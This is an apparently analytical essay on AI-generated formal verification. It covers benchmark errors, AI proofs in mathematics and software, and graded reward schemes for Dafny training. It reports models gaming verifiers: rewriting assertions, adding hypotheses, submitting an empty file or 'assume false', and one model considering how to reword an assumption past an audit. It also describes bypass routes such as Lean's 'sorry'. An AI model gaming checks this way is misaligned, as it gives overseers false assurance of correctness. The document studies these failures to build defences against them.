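Errors in one benchmark can spread to others. Bursuc and colleagues' 2025 vericoding benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Its 161 Lean tasks based on HumanEval come from CLEVER. The nine models together solved only 8.1% of those tasks, and CLEVER's flawed references must have caused some of the failures.

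The benchmark protects its specifications well against tampering. Models return only the text for marked gaps, and a script inserts it into the original file. The script also rejects known ways to bypass the verifier, such as Lean's `sorry`. Bursuc and colleagues foresaw that a model could open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would make the verifier ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

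To check the specifications, the researchers had a language model compare each translation with its source and inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications behind these successes were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The overall share of faulty specifications could be quite different from 24%, because the sample gives small sources as much weight as large ones and excludes specifications that no program can satisfy, since those tasks never produce a success.

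Bursuc and colleagues reply that a task with a faulty specification is still valid, though it differs from the one they intended. This defence is reasonable only if the benchmark measures how well models meet a given specification.

The nine models together solved 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, compared with 82% of the Dafny tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. It solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 calls per task, while GPT-5, the best single model in 2025, had solved 22.5%. Most of the gain came from the new procedure, which let the model reason, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts. With reasoning switched off and a procedure close to the original, GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6%.

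The 95.0% applies to a selected part of the benchmark. Yao excluded the subsets whose specifications came from informal documentation, Python programs or, in part, code collected on GitHub, for much the same reason that Tan filtered training tasks. Even so, language models had translated 234 of the 423 remaining specifications from Dafny or Verus.

Scores on other benchmarks are also close to the maximum. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench. When scores are this high, a few faulty tasks can decide which system ranks first.

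### Broken programs in DafnyBench

A benchmark with sound specifications can still give models broken tasks. *DafnyPro* reports that 70 of DafnyBench's 782 programs did not compile in the form that models received. The script that removed the annotations mishandled invariants longer than one line. In one program, it deleted the first line of an invariant and left an `if` expression between the loop's condition and its body.

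Repairing the 70 programs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 3.6 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4.0, or about 30 programs each, so earlier scores were probably a few points too low. Models could still solve some of the broken programs, however. On the original data, only 91% of the programs compiled, but the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 96.8% between them. DafnyBench requires models to return the whole program, so they had presumably deleted the stray text.

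The same freedom lets a model change code that was fine. In one of DafnyPro's examples, a model changed a starting value from `a+1` to `a`, and the altered program verified. DafnyPro prevents this by stripping the annotations from the model's answer and requiring the rest to be identical to the original.

### Altered programs and contamination

In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models inflate pass rates by changing the code or the assertions they are meant to verify. They collected 630 C programs, each with an assertion, a claim that must hold at a given point in the program. Models had to write the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that would let the verifier Frama-C prove the assertion. The researchers first counted every answer that Frama-C accepted, then only those that left the code and the assertions unchanged.

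They also wanted to limit contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training, so that its pass rate partly measures memory. They therefore put 270 programs from older sources in one set and 360 from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual verification competition, in another. The table gives average pass rates for a single attempt.

| | Older programs, all passes | Older programs, unaltered | 2025 set, all passes | 2025 set, unaltered |
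|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models without reasoning | 23.7% | 17.9% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Six models with reasoning | 38.1% | 30.8% | 12.4% | 10.2% |

Between about a sixth and a third of the passes disappeared, except for Llama 3.3 70B on the 2025 set, which lost 93%. Some of the changes were harmless, such as turning a variable into a constant, but others made the task easier. One assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and the model rewrote it to allow 1 as well. Sosso and colleagues had similar trouble with Kimi, which in early runs sometimes added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove.

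The much lower scores on the 2025 set are consistent with contamination in the older one but don't establish it. Xu and colleagues show that the newer programs are longer and more complex, so models would probably have done worse on them anyway. SV-COMP also reuses tasks from one year to the next, so some programs in the 2025 set may be older than the split suggests. A better test would compare old and new programs of similar difficulty.

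Contamination could have inflated the number of proofs that the newer models completed, but it is less of a concern for the CLEVER audit's main finding. A model that had memorised the references would tend to reproduce them, errors included, rather than reject half of them. Sosso and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff precedes CLEVER's release, on 16 randomly chosen tasks. It flagged the reference as wrong on seven of the nine flawed tasks and on none of the other seven.

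### Benchmarks that invite correction

In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) point out that test-based benchmarks have repeatedly needed strengthening, as when HumanEval+ replaced HumanEval. In their benchmark, an agent must turn a Python program into a Lean implementation with specifications and tests. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's launch page for VeriBench shows pairs of Lean files for the same task and compares them on both whether they compile and how fully they state what they should.

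*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 larger Lean projects, builds auditing into the evaluation. If an agent can prove that no program satisfies a specification, the proof is used to correct the task. Such a proof would have exposed the error in task 49 but not the one in the encryption task, because a program can satisfy a specification that describes decryption. *Vero* therefore also includes a manual review of every specification.

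## Case reports of AI-written proofs in mathematics and software

Benchmark creators can correct a faulty specification because they know what task they intended. Open mathematical problems and existing software often have no formal specification, so someone has to write one before an AI system can prove anything about them.

Checking what a formal proof establishes is easy when the theorem is famous and has a short statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than anyone will read. But to know what it establishes, a reader mainly has to check one line, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

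A formal proof solves a different problem if its formal statement differs from the problem people had in mind. Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may depart from the written proof published with it. The theorem is then proved, but nobody has checked the written argument.

### Open problems with an easier version

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many only a sentence or two long. A website collects them, and AI systems have been working through the list since 2025.

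Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that on January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs. The problem statement on the website was vague, and the proof settled one version of it, but it was unclear whether Erdős had intended that version. Two days later, Aristotle produced another formal proof based on a response by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and the problem was then considered fully solved.

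Problem 124, which Aristotle had worked on in November 2025, shows how small the difference in wording can be. The problem starts with a list of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, whose sizes meet a certain condition. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The answer depends on whether 1, which is any base to the power 0, counts as a power. If it doesn't, the bases must not share a common factor, because with only even bases, for example, every sum would be even. Aristotle proved the version that allows 1, which needs no such condition and turned out to have a short proof. Erdős and three co-authors had conjectured the harder version, which excludes 1, in 1996, and Aristotle's proof did not settle it. According to the Erdős Problems website, it is unclear which version Erdős meant when he later posed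 the question alone.

Such misreadings may be common. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues report on a Google DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems. Of the 200 candidate solutions that DeepMind graded, 137 had fundamental errors, 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not intended, and only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Lean would have exposed the 137 flawed arguments, but if someone had formalised the same misreadings, it would have accepted proofs of the other 50. A complete Lean proof therefore closes only part of the gap between a candidate solution and a meaningfully correct one. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating research papers into Lean, cites the 6.5% figure and suggests that such a proof closes the whole gap.

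In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several reactions from the Lean community's chat. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement there without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that, in algebraic geometry, the system seemed to have proved only what Lean's mathematical library already contained. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI models. The complaints concern only a small part of the collection, so they don't give an overall error rate.

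### A wrong proof that became a correct one

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly concerned with the other kind of mismatch, in which the theorem is right but the formal proof differs from the written one. Their simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a false proof of it. According to this proof, −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root, so

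p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and both factors are non-negative for the allowed values of x. Setting x = 0 refutes the factorisation, because p(0) is 1 and the product on the right is −1. The last step is wrong as well, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

The researchers gave this argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for it as a Lean proof. The model returned a valid proof with the roots the right way round. A proof of this kind needs only a few lines:

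```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
      = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The third and fourth lines state the correct factorisation, and the command `ring` proves it by algebra. The last line uses the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 is at least 0. If the model had kept the factorisation from the written proof, `ring` would have failed.

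Lean's acceptance therefore establishes the theorem, but it does not confirm the written proof, which contains the false statement that −1 is a double root.

This can happen even when the written proof is correct. In another example, Bastounis and colleagues supplied an argument that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is non-negative for any real symmetric matrix A. Their argument first changes coordinates so that A is diagonal. GPT-6 Astra left that step out and showed directly that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

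These mismatches come from a repair loop that can change the proof but not the theorem, and no step compares the Lean proof with the written argument. When the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) used a proof draft from ChatGPT, and Aristotle formalised all of the paper's results in Lean. Only afterwards did the researchers notice a gap in the draft, which relied on a map never sending two inputs to the same output when in fact it could. This confused them because the formal proof was already complete. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the map with a variant that worked, and they put the variant in the paper. If they had relied on the Lean result alone, they would have published a wrong proof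 of a true theorem.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth has been one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. OpenAI published both a written paper and a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they dispute that it also verifies the written argument.

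Their first example is Lemma 8.6 in the paper, which concerns a function F of two periodic variables and the operation N⁻¹, which undoes a particular kind of differentiation. The lemma bounds the result and its derivatives up to order m by using some of the derivatives of F. The paper uses m + 4 of them and the Lean code uses m + 5:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value of F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and the constants C and K may depend on m but not on F.

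The difference comes from the way the two proofs add up a series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of integers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about |k|^−(m+4). Undoing the differentiation can enlarge it by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result enlarges it by |k|^m. Together these give

|k|^(−(m+4) + 1 + m) = |k|^−3

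The number of frequencies of size near r is roughly proportional to r, so the waves add up to something like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite. With one fewer derivative, it would be the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result based on the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative than the paper does.

The Lean estimate is strictly weaker than Lemma 8.6, so the code does not verify the lemma as printed. But the printed lemma follows from the calculation above, given the bound on how much N⁻¹ can enlarge a wave. That calculation is essentially the paper's own proof and is short enough to check by hand, so the mismatch does not point to a mistake in the paper. The main theorem evidently doesn't depend on the difference either, since the Lean proof uses only the weaker estimate to prove it.

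The other example is inequality 10.19, which bounds a pressure term and helps to show that two solutions with certain properties must be identical. The paper's bound uses the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's inequality can't be recovered from the Lean version. The paper's proof also cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operator. Perhaps the cited theorem was not available in Lean, so the model had to work around it.

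Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They conclude that it should go through the same peer review as any other proof, which seems right. They found the discrepancies partly by asking GPT-6 Astra to look for them, in prompts that already stated their concern. They then analysed the paper and the code themselves. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which they have examined only briefly.

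OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalisations of "the results presented" in the two papers. This is accurate for the main Navier–Stokes theorem but not for every numbered estimate in the paper. Readers would benefit from a list that pairs each lemma with the Lean declaration that proves it and marks any differences.

The dispute matters more for mathematics than it would for software. A user of a verified program needs the program to work and cares little about how the proof goes. Mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can reuse, and they will learn those from the paper, not from millions of lines of Lean.

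### Errors that formalisation exposed

Turning an argument into Lean often reveals its errors, although Bastounis and colleagues are right that a Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol formalised almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) at its author's request, which took eight days of continuous work. On the second day, the formalisation revealed gaps in the arguments for two cases, which several independent AI reviews had missed. The model repaired both the written proofs and the Lean versions.

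Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar discovery. Succinct, which develops cryptographic proof systems, had claimed in a paper that one of its protocols was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. Formalising the 30 pages of mathematics showed that the protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge, so it might leak a negligible amount of information. The mistake was in the theorem itself, which made it harder to miss than a mistake in a proof. A model can silently replace a bad argument for a true theorem, but it can't prove a false theorem, so someone notices the failure.

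### The undecidability argument

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, but their argument starts from a definition that may not define anything.

Suppose a textbook contains a numbered list of polynomials with integer coefficients. For one of them, the book defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

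has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If the polynomial is x₁² − n, the equation can be solved for n = 0 and n = 1 but not for n = 2. The smallest n without a solution is therefore 2, r is 1/3, and the remark is true. But if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has a solution for every n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always works. No smallest n without a solution exists, so the r that the remark describes does not exist either.

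Lean can accept a translation of the remark in both cases. Its library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. With the second polynomial, the code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the identity holds, as it does for any number. But the translated definition no longer matches the textbook. A faithful translator would have to notice that r doesn't exist and decline to translate the remark.

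To do this for every polynomial on the list, a translator would have to decide whether the statement

there is an n such that, for all x₁, …, xₖ, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0

is true. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomials once k is at least 9. The proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to determine whether any such equation has a solution. For every computer program, one can construct a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on the input n. The statement above then means that the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding that is harder than the halting problem, so even a machine that could always tell whether a program halts on a given input would not be enough. By adding further alternations of "there is" and "for all" to the definition of n, the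 researchers obtain problems at every higher finite level of difficulty.

The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only a translator that gives the right answer for every possible text. A translator could still succeed on nearly all the texts that people write. Termination is also undecidable in general, yet Dafny routinely proves it for ordinary programs. A translator could also report that it can't determine whether the definition makes sense and ask the author for a proof. Or it could state the remark conditionally, as "if such an n exists, then the identity holds." That makes the textbook's hidden assumption explicit, although it is debatable whether the translation is still faithful.

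The repair loop rewards only acceptance, which explains the mismatches found so far better than the theorem does. The theorem doesn't explain those in the Navier–Stokes code, since anyone who compares the two estimates can see that m + 4 differs from m + 5. It also doesn't show how often real translations go wrong, and it gives no reason to prefer human reviewers, who have no general method for deciding such questions either.

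### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Most existing software has no formal specification, and writing one for each program would be slow. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used existing tests as specifications instead. Claude then proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

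The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source libraries on enormous numbers of random inputs in search of crashes. Each library has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to some of the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
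2. A script combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. The resulting theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, has a small kernel for checking proofs.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the script generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

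Nobody wrote a specification by hand. The property was the same for every library, that the harness never fails, but what this meant depended on what each harness did. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and check that the result equals the original, so in those cases the proof covers that equality too.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. For comparison, the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years.

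The search for proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions logic errors and buffer overflows, including one overflow in the XML parser libexpat. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

Letting Claude patch the code also gave it a way to cheat. A file parser that rejects every file never crashes, so a patch that made the parser do this would satisfy the theorem without changing the harness. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. This seems a sensible defence, but trust in the patched libraries then depends on the audit as well as on Rocq.

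According to OpenNET, Claude also proved stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also generated an interpreter for part of Python and a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal account of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. Such a test can check whether the formal account is accurate, which the proof can't do. If the interpreter provably follows the account, any difference from CPython probably means that the account is inexact.

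### The limits of a no-crash proof

The guarantee applies to a simplified computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the assumptions: the program runs in a single thread, contains all the code it needs, has a fixed memory budget and runs on RISC-V under a model of Linux. The proof therefore does not cover faults that involve several threads, libraries loaded at run time or misbehaving hardware. It also does not cover bugs in parts of the library that the harness never reaches.

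Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. Extending the 123-library project to x86 would take considerable work, because the x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof that covers the whole run of an ordinary x86 program under Linux.

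Lim and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply on any processor. A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so a proof about the harness covers only that way of using the library. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. Its reading function works roughly like this:

```
read(wanted):
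  if position >= size: return 0
  if wanted > size: wanted = size
  copy "wanted" bytes, starting at "position"
  position = position + wanted
```

The third line is wrong because it should limit the request to the bytes that remain, size − position. Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at position 40 and copies 40 bytes, 16 of which lie beyond the end of the data. A fuzz harness that opens the data, reads once and closes it never triggers the bug, because at position 0 the number of remaining bytes equals the size. The theorem about that harness is true and its proof is valid, but the library still has a memory error that any normal user could encounter.

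In effect, the harness is a precondition that excludes real uses. To measure how much it excludes, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. They counted the share of each library's public functions that appear in the fuzz harness and compared it with the share in new harnesses they built with AI agents.

| Library | Fuzz harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
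| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cjson | 6.5% | 100% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These percentages probably understate what the proofs cover, because a function in the harness may call other public functions that aren't counted. They could also overstate it, because a harness can call every function but in only one order.

The new harnesses treat the input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation, such as open, read or close, and a value for it. The harnesses skip operations that would misuse the library, such as reading after closing, so every input produces a legitimate sequence of calls. A proof about such a harness would cover any legitimate sequence, including two reads in a row. In the example, an attempted proof would fail and expose the bug.

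The agents read each library's code and documentation to work out which sequences are legitimate, then wrote the ordering rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The researchers reviewed the harnesses by hand, but only lightly. A mistake in the ordering rules would again produce a proof of the wrong thing. For example, a rule that wrongly forbade a second read would hide the bug.

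The small library is invented, so it doesn't show that any real library in the project has such a bug. Lim and colleagues report finding new bugs when they tested the real libraries with their harnesses, but they don't list the bugs or say how many there were.

### Bugs in earlier verified systems

Researchers found similar weaknesses in verified software before language models wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. IronFleet was verified with Dafny, and the other two with the prover now called Rocq. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

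| Location of the bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the most intricate part of each system. The bugs they did find came from false assumptions about what surrounded the protocols. Testing later found two similar bugs in and around lean-zip.

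In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generates random C code, compiled the code with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

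One of the compilers, CompCert, had been mostly formally verified. Early versions produced some wrong code because of errors in parts that the proof did not yet cover. But even after about six years of processor time, the researchers found none of the errors in its verified optimisation stages that they had found in the same stages of every other compiler. This is strong evidence that verification removes bugs from the code it covers, at least when the specification is good. Compilers are a favourable case because their specification is fairly clear: the compiled program should behave like the original.

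CompCert also had one problem in its formal model of the processor, which did not include the 16-bit limit on a number in a PowerPC instruction. As a result, the compiler sometimes generated the instruction with a number too large to fit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

The formal models that proofs rely on can still be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, on RISC-V. The project found 11 bugs in the kernel, one in the formal model of the processor, and one in the tool that exports that model to Lean. The processor model was one of the proof's assumptions, so an unnoticed bug in it could have undermined the result. The theorems also don't cover whether every process keeps making progress or whether one process can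 read another's data.

### Whether the bottleneck has moved

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. He expected the remaining challenge to be specifying the right properties, which would require expertise but much less work than writing proofs by hand.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find more. But they point out that a run in which the model writes everything does not yet establish that the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Succinct likewise found it harder to write the definitions and statements that people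 must trust than to have Claude prove the theorems. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but is not much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

Some of these people have a commercial interest in the question. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and modelling and would benefit from a shortage of good specifications. Anthropic sells the model that writes the proofs, and Zellic, where Leip works, sells security reviews. Lim and colleagues are academics, but they have spent a decade on fuzzing and are proposing their own harnesses as the solution.

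Independent evidence also supports the claim that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. For example, in one run Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem derived from VeriContest, while other models still often failed to write adequate specifications for its problems. But the bottleneck has probably moved only for some kinds of property. For some targets, Anthropic published specifications that Claude could not prove, and those specifications required only that a harness never fail.

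Lim and colleagues have released their own harnesses as open challenges, and they expect them to be much harder to prove than fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness calls a few functions in a fixed order from a fresh start, so a proof can follow the calls step by step. The new harnesses allow call sequences of any length, so the proof needs an invariant that describes every state the library can reach. For the small reading library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size. For a real library, it has to describe data structures in memory and which part of the program owns them, at the level of machine code.

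## Experiments that reward more than acceptance

A model rewarded only for a verifier's acceptance gets the same reward for a weak specification as for a good one. Three recent experiments add to that signal. Ma and colleagues fix the specification in advance, give partial credit for incomplete proofs and penalise cheating. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, let the model write the specification and reward it when that specification is at least as strong as a reference. Misu and colleagues give coding agents the Spec-Harness scores while the agents work.

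### Partial credit for incomplete proofs

Ma and colleagues train models to work on a program for up to 20 turns. On each turn the model can call the verifier, run the program, check it for forbidden changes or submit it, and the best submission counts. In the annotation repair task, the model receives a correct program with its specification and writes the missing annotations. In the code generation task, it receives the specification and writes both the program and the proof.

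Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing. The new reward therefore depends on how many proof obligations an attempt proves. Before the model starts, a script runs the verifier on the program as the model will receive it and records how many obligations of each kind are still open. If a category has N open obligations and the model's submission leaves e failures, the share proved is

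max(0, N − e) / N

The obligation ratio R is the weighted average of these shares over all categories in which N is above 0:

R = sum of (weight × share proved) / sum of weights

| | Postconditions | Preconditions at calls | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Whatever the model is mainly supposed to supply gets more weight. When the weights were equal in code generation, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one whose postcondition was proved in a simple case.

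The model can't shrink N, because the script records it before the model writes anything. The model's own annotations never count as obligations, so the model gets no reward for proving a trivial invariant such as `true`.

### Hidden probes for the intermediate steps

A specification doesn't state the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof and use them as extra obligations that the model isn't shown, called hidden probes. For example, one invariant in the program `Largest` is that `m` occurs in the part of the list already read. A probe would assert this at the start of the loop in the model's program, and Dafny would have to prove it from the model's own invariants.

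Inserting the probe as another invariant would not work. When Dafny checks that a loop preserves its invariants, it assumes that all of them held at the start of the iteration, so it would assume the probe while trying to prove it. The researchers tried both methods on programs with only empty invariants. Most probes passed as invariants, but only about a third as many passed as separate assertions.

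The method also drops any probe that Dafny can prove without annotations. This removes about two-thirds of the candidate probes on DafnyBench and leaves most of the benchmark's repair tasks with none, so the method mainly affects the harder tasks.

One logged episode shows how the ratio works. The program counts how often a key occurs in an array and sets a flag if the count is exactly one. The logged scores are consistent with one open postcondition, with weight 0.5, and two probes in the invariant category, with weight 1.

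| Attempt | What the model did | Obligation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimed, wrongly, that the count never exceeds one | (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33 |
| 2 | Replaced this with an invariant linking the flag to the count | (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67 |
| 3 | Added an assertion about the whole array, which Dafny could not prove | 1.0 |
| 4 | Added the missing step, and the program verified | 1.0 |

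A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three attempts the same score of 0. The third attempt had a perfect ratio even though its proof was incomplete, because the only remaining failure was in an assertion the model had added.

### Four submissions and their scores

An audit looks for two kinds of cheating. The specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. Reformatting is allowed, but adding, deleting or changing a clause is not. This catches added clauses, which AxDafny's script could miss because it only confirmed that the original clauses were still there. The proof check searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof.

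The score of a submission is

score = R − A − 3B + 2V

where A is 1 if the specification check fails, B is 1 if the proof check fails, and V is 1 if the program verifies and passes both checks. Otherwise each is 0. Four submissions from the paper's logs cover the main cases:

| Submission | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: the fourth attempt above | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Partial: the second attempt above | 0.67 | 0.67 |
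| Altered specification: an empty file | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| Assumed step: `assume false` | 1 − 1 − 3 | −3 |

Dafny accepted the bottom two. The empty file, which came from a task about removing odd numbers from an array, verified because it contained nothing to prove.

The task in the last row is to find a whole number whose square lies strictly between two bounds that are more than 2 apart. No whole number has a square between 4 and 8, so no program can meet the specification. The model identified this problem and wrote `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept any claim that follows. It also left out a method that the audit required and lost another point. On the next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

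An honest submission scores at least 0, never submitting scores −1.5, and a submission with an assumed step scores at most −2. On an impossible task, the model therefore scores higher by giving up than by cheating, and highest by submitting what it can prove.

### Results against other training methods

The main comparison uses Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on held-out tasks from DafnyBench. A task counts as solved if the final program passes both Dafny and the audit.

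| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On code generation, the graded reward beat the pass-or-fail reward by 28 of the 124 held-out tasks. Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run on these same tasks, so the scores of all the trained models are probably a little high. But they chose checkpoints the same way for each method, so this can't explain a gap as large as 22 points.

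Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model, the proof specialist, which was trained on annotation repair and then frozen. During code generation, it rewrote the annotations in every submission, and the episode kept whichever version scored higher. A run without the specialist reached 88.7%, far above the pass-or-fail run, even though that run had its own specialist.

The researchers attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where only the graded reward can rank the attempts. That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in both settings, yet the two rewards ended only two tasks apart on annotation repair. Annotation repair is also the only setting with hidden probes, so these results give little evidence that the probes help. The probes may matter more on SWE-Proof, a benchmark with much longer proofs.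 The graded reward raised annotation repair there from 3.1% to 68.8%, but that experiment had no pass-or-fail run for comparison.

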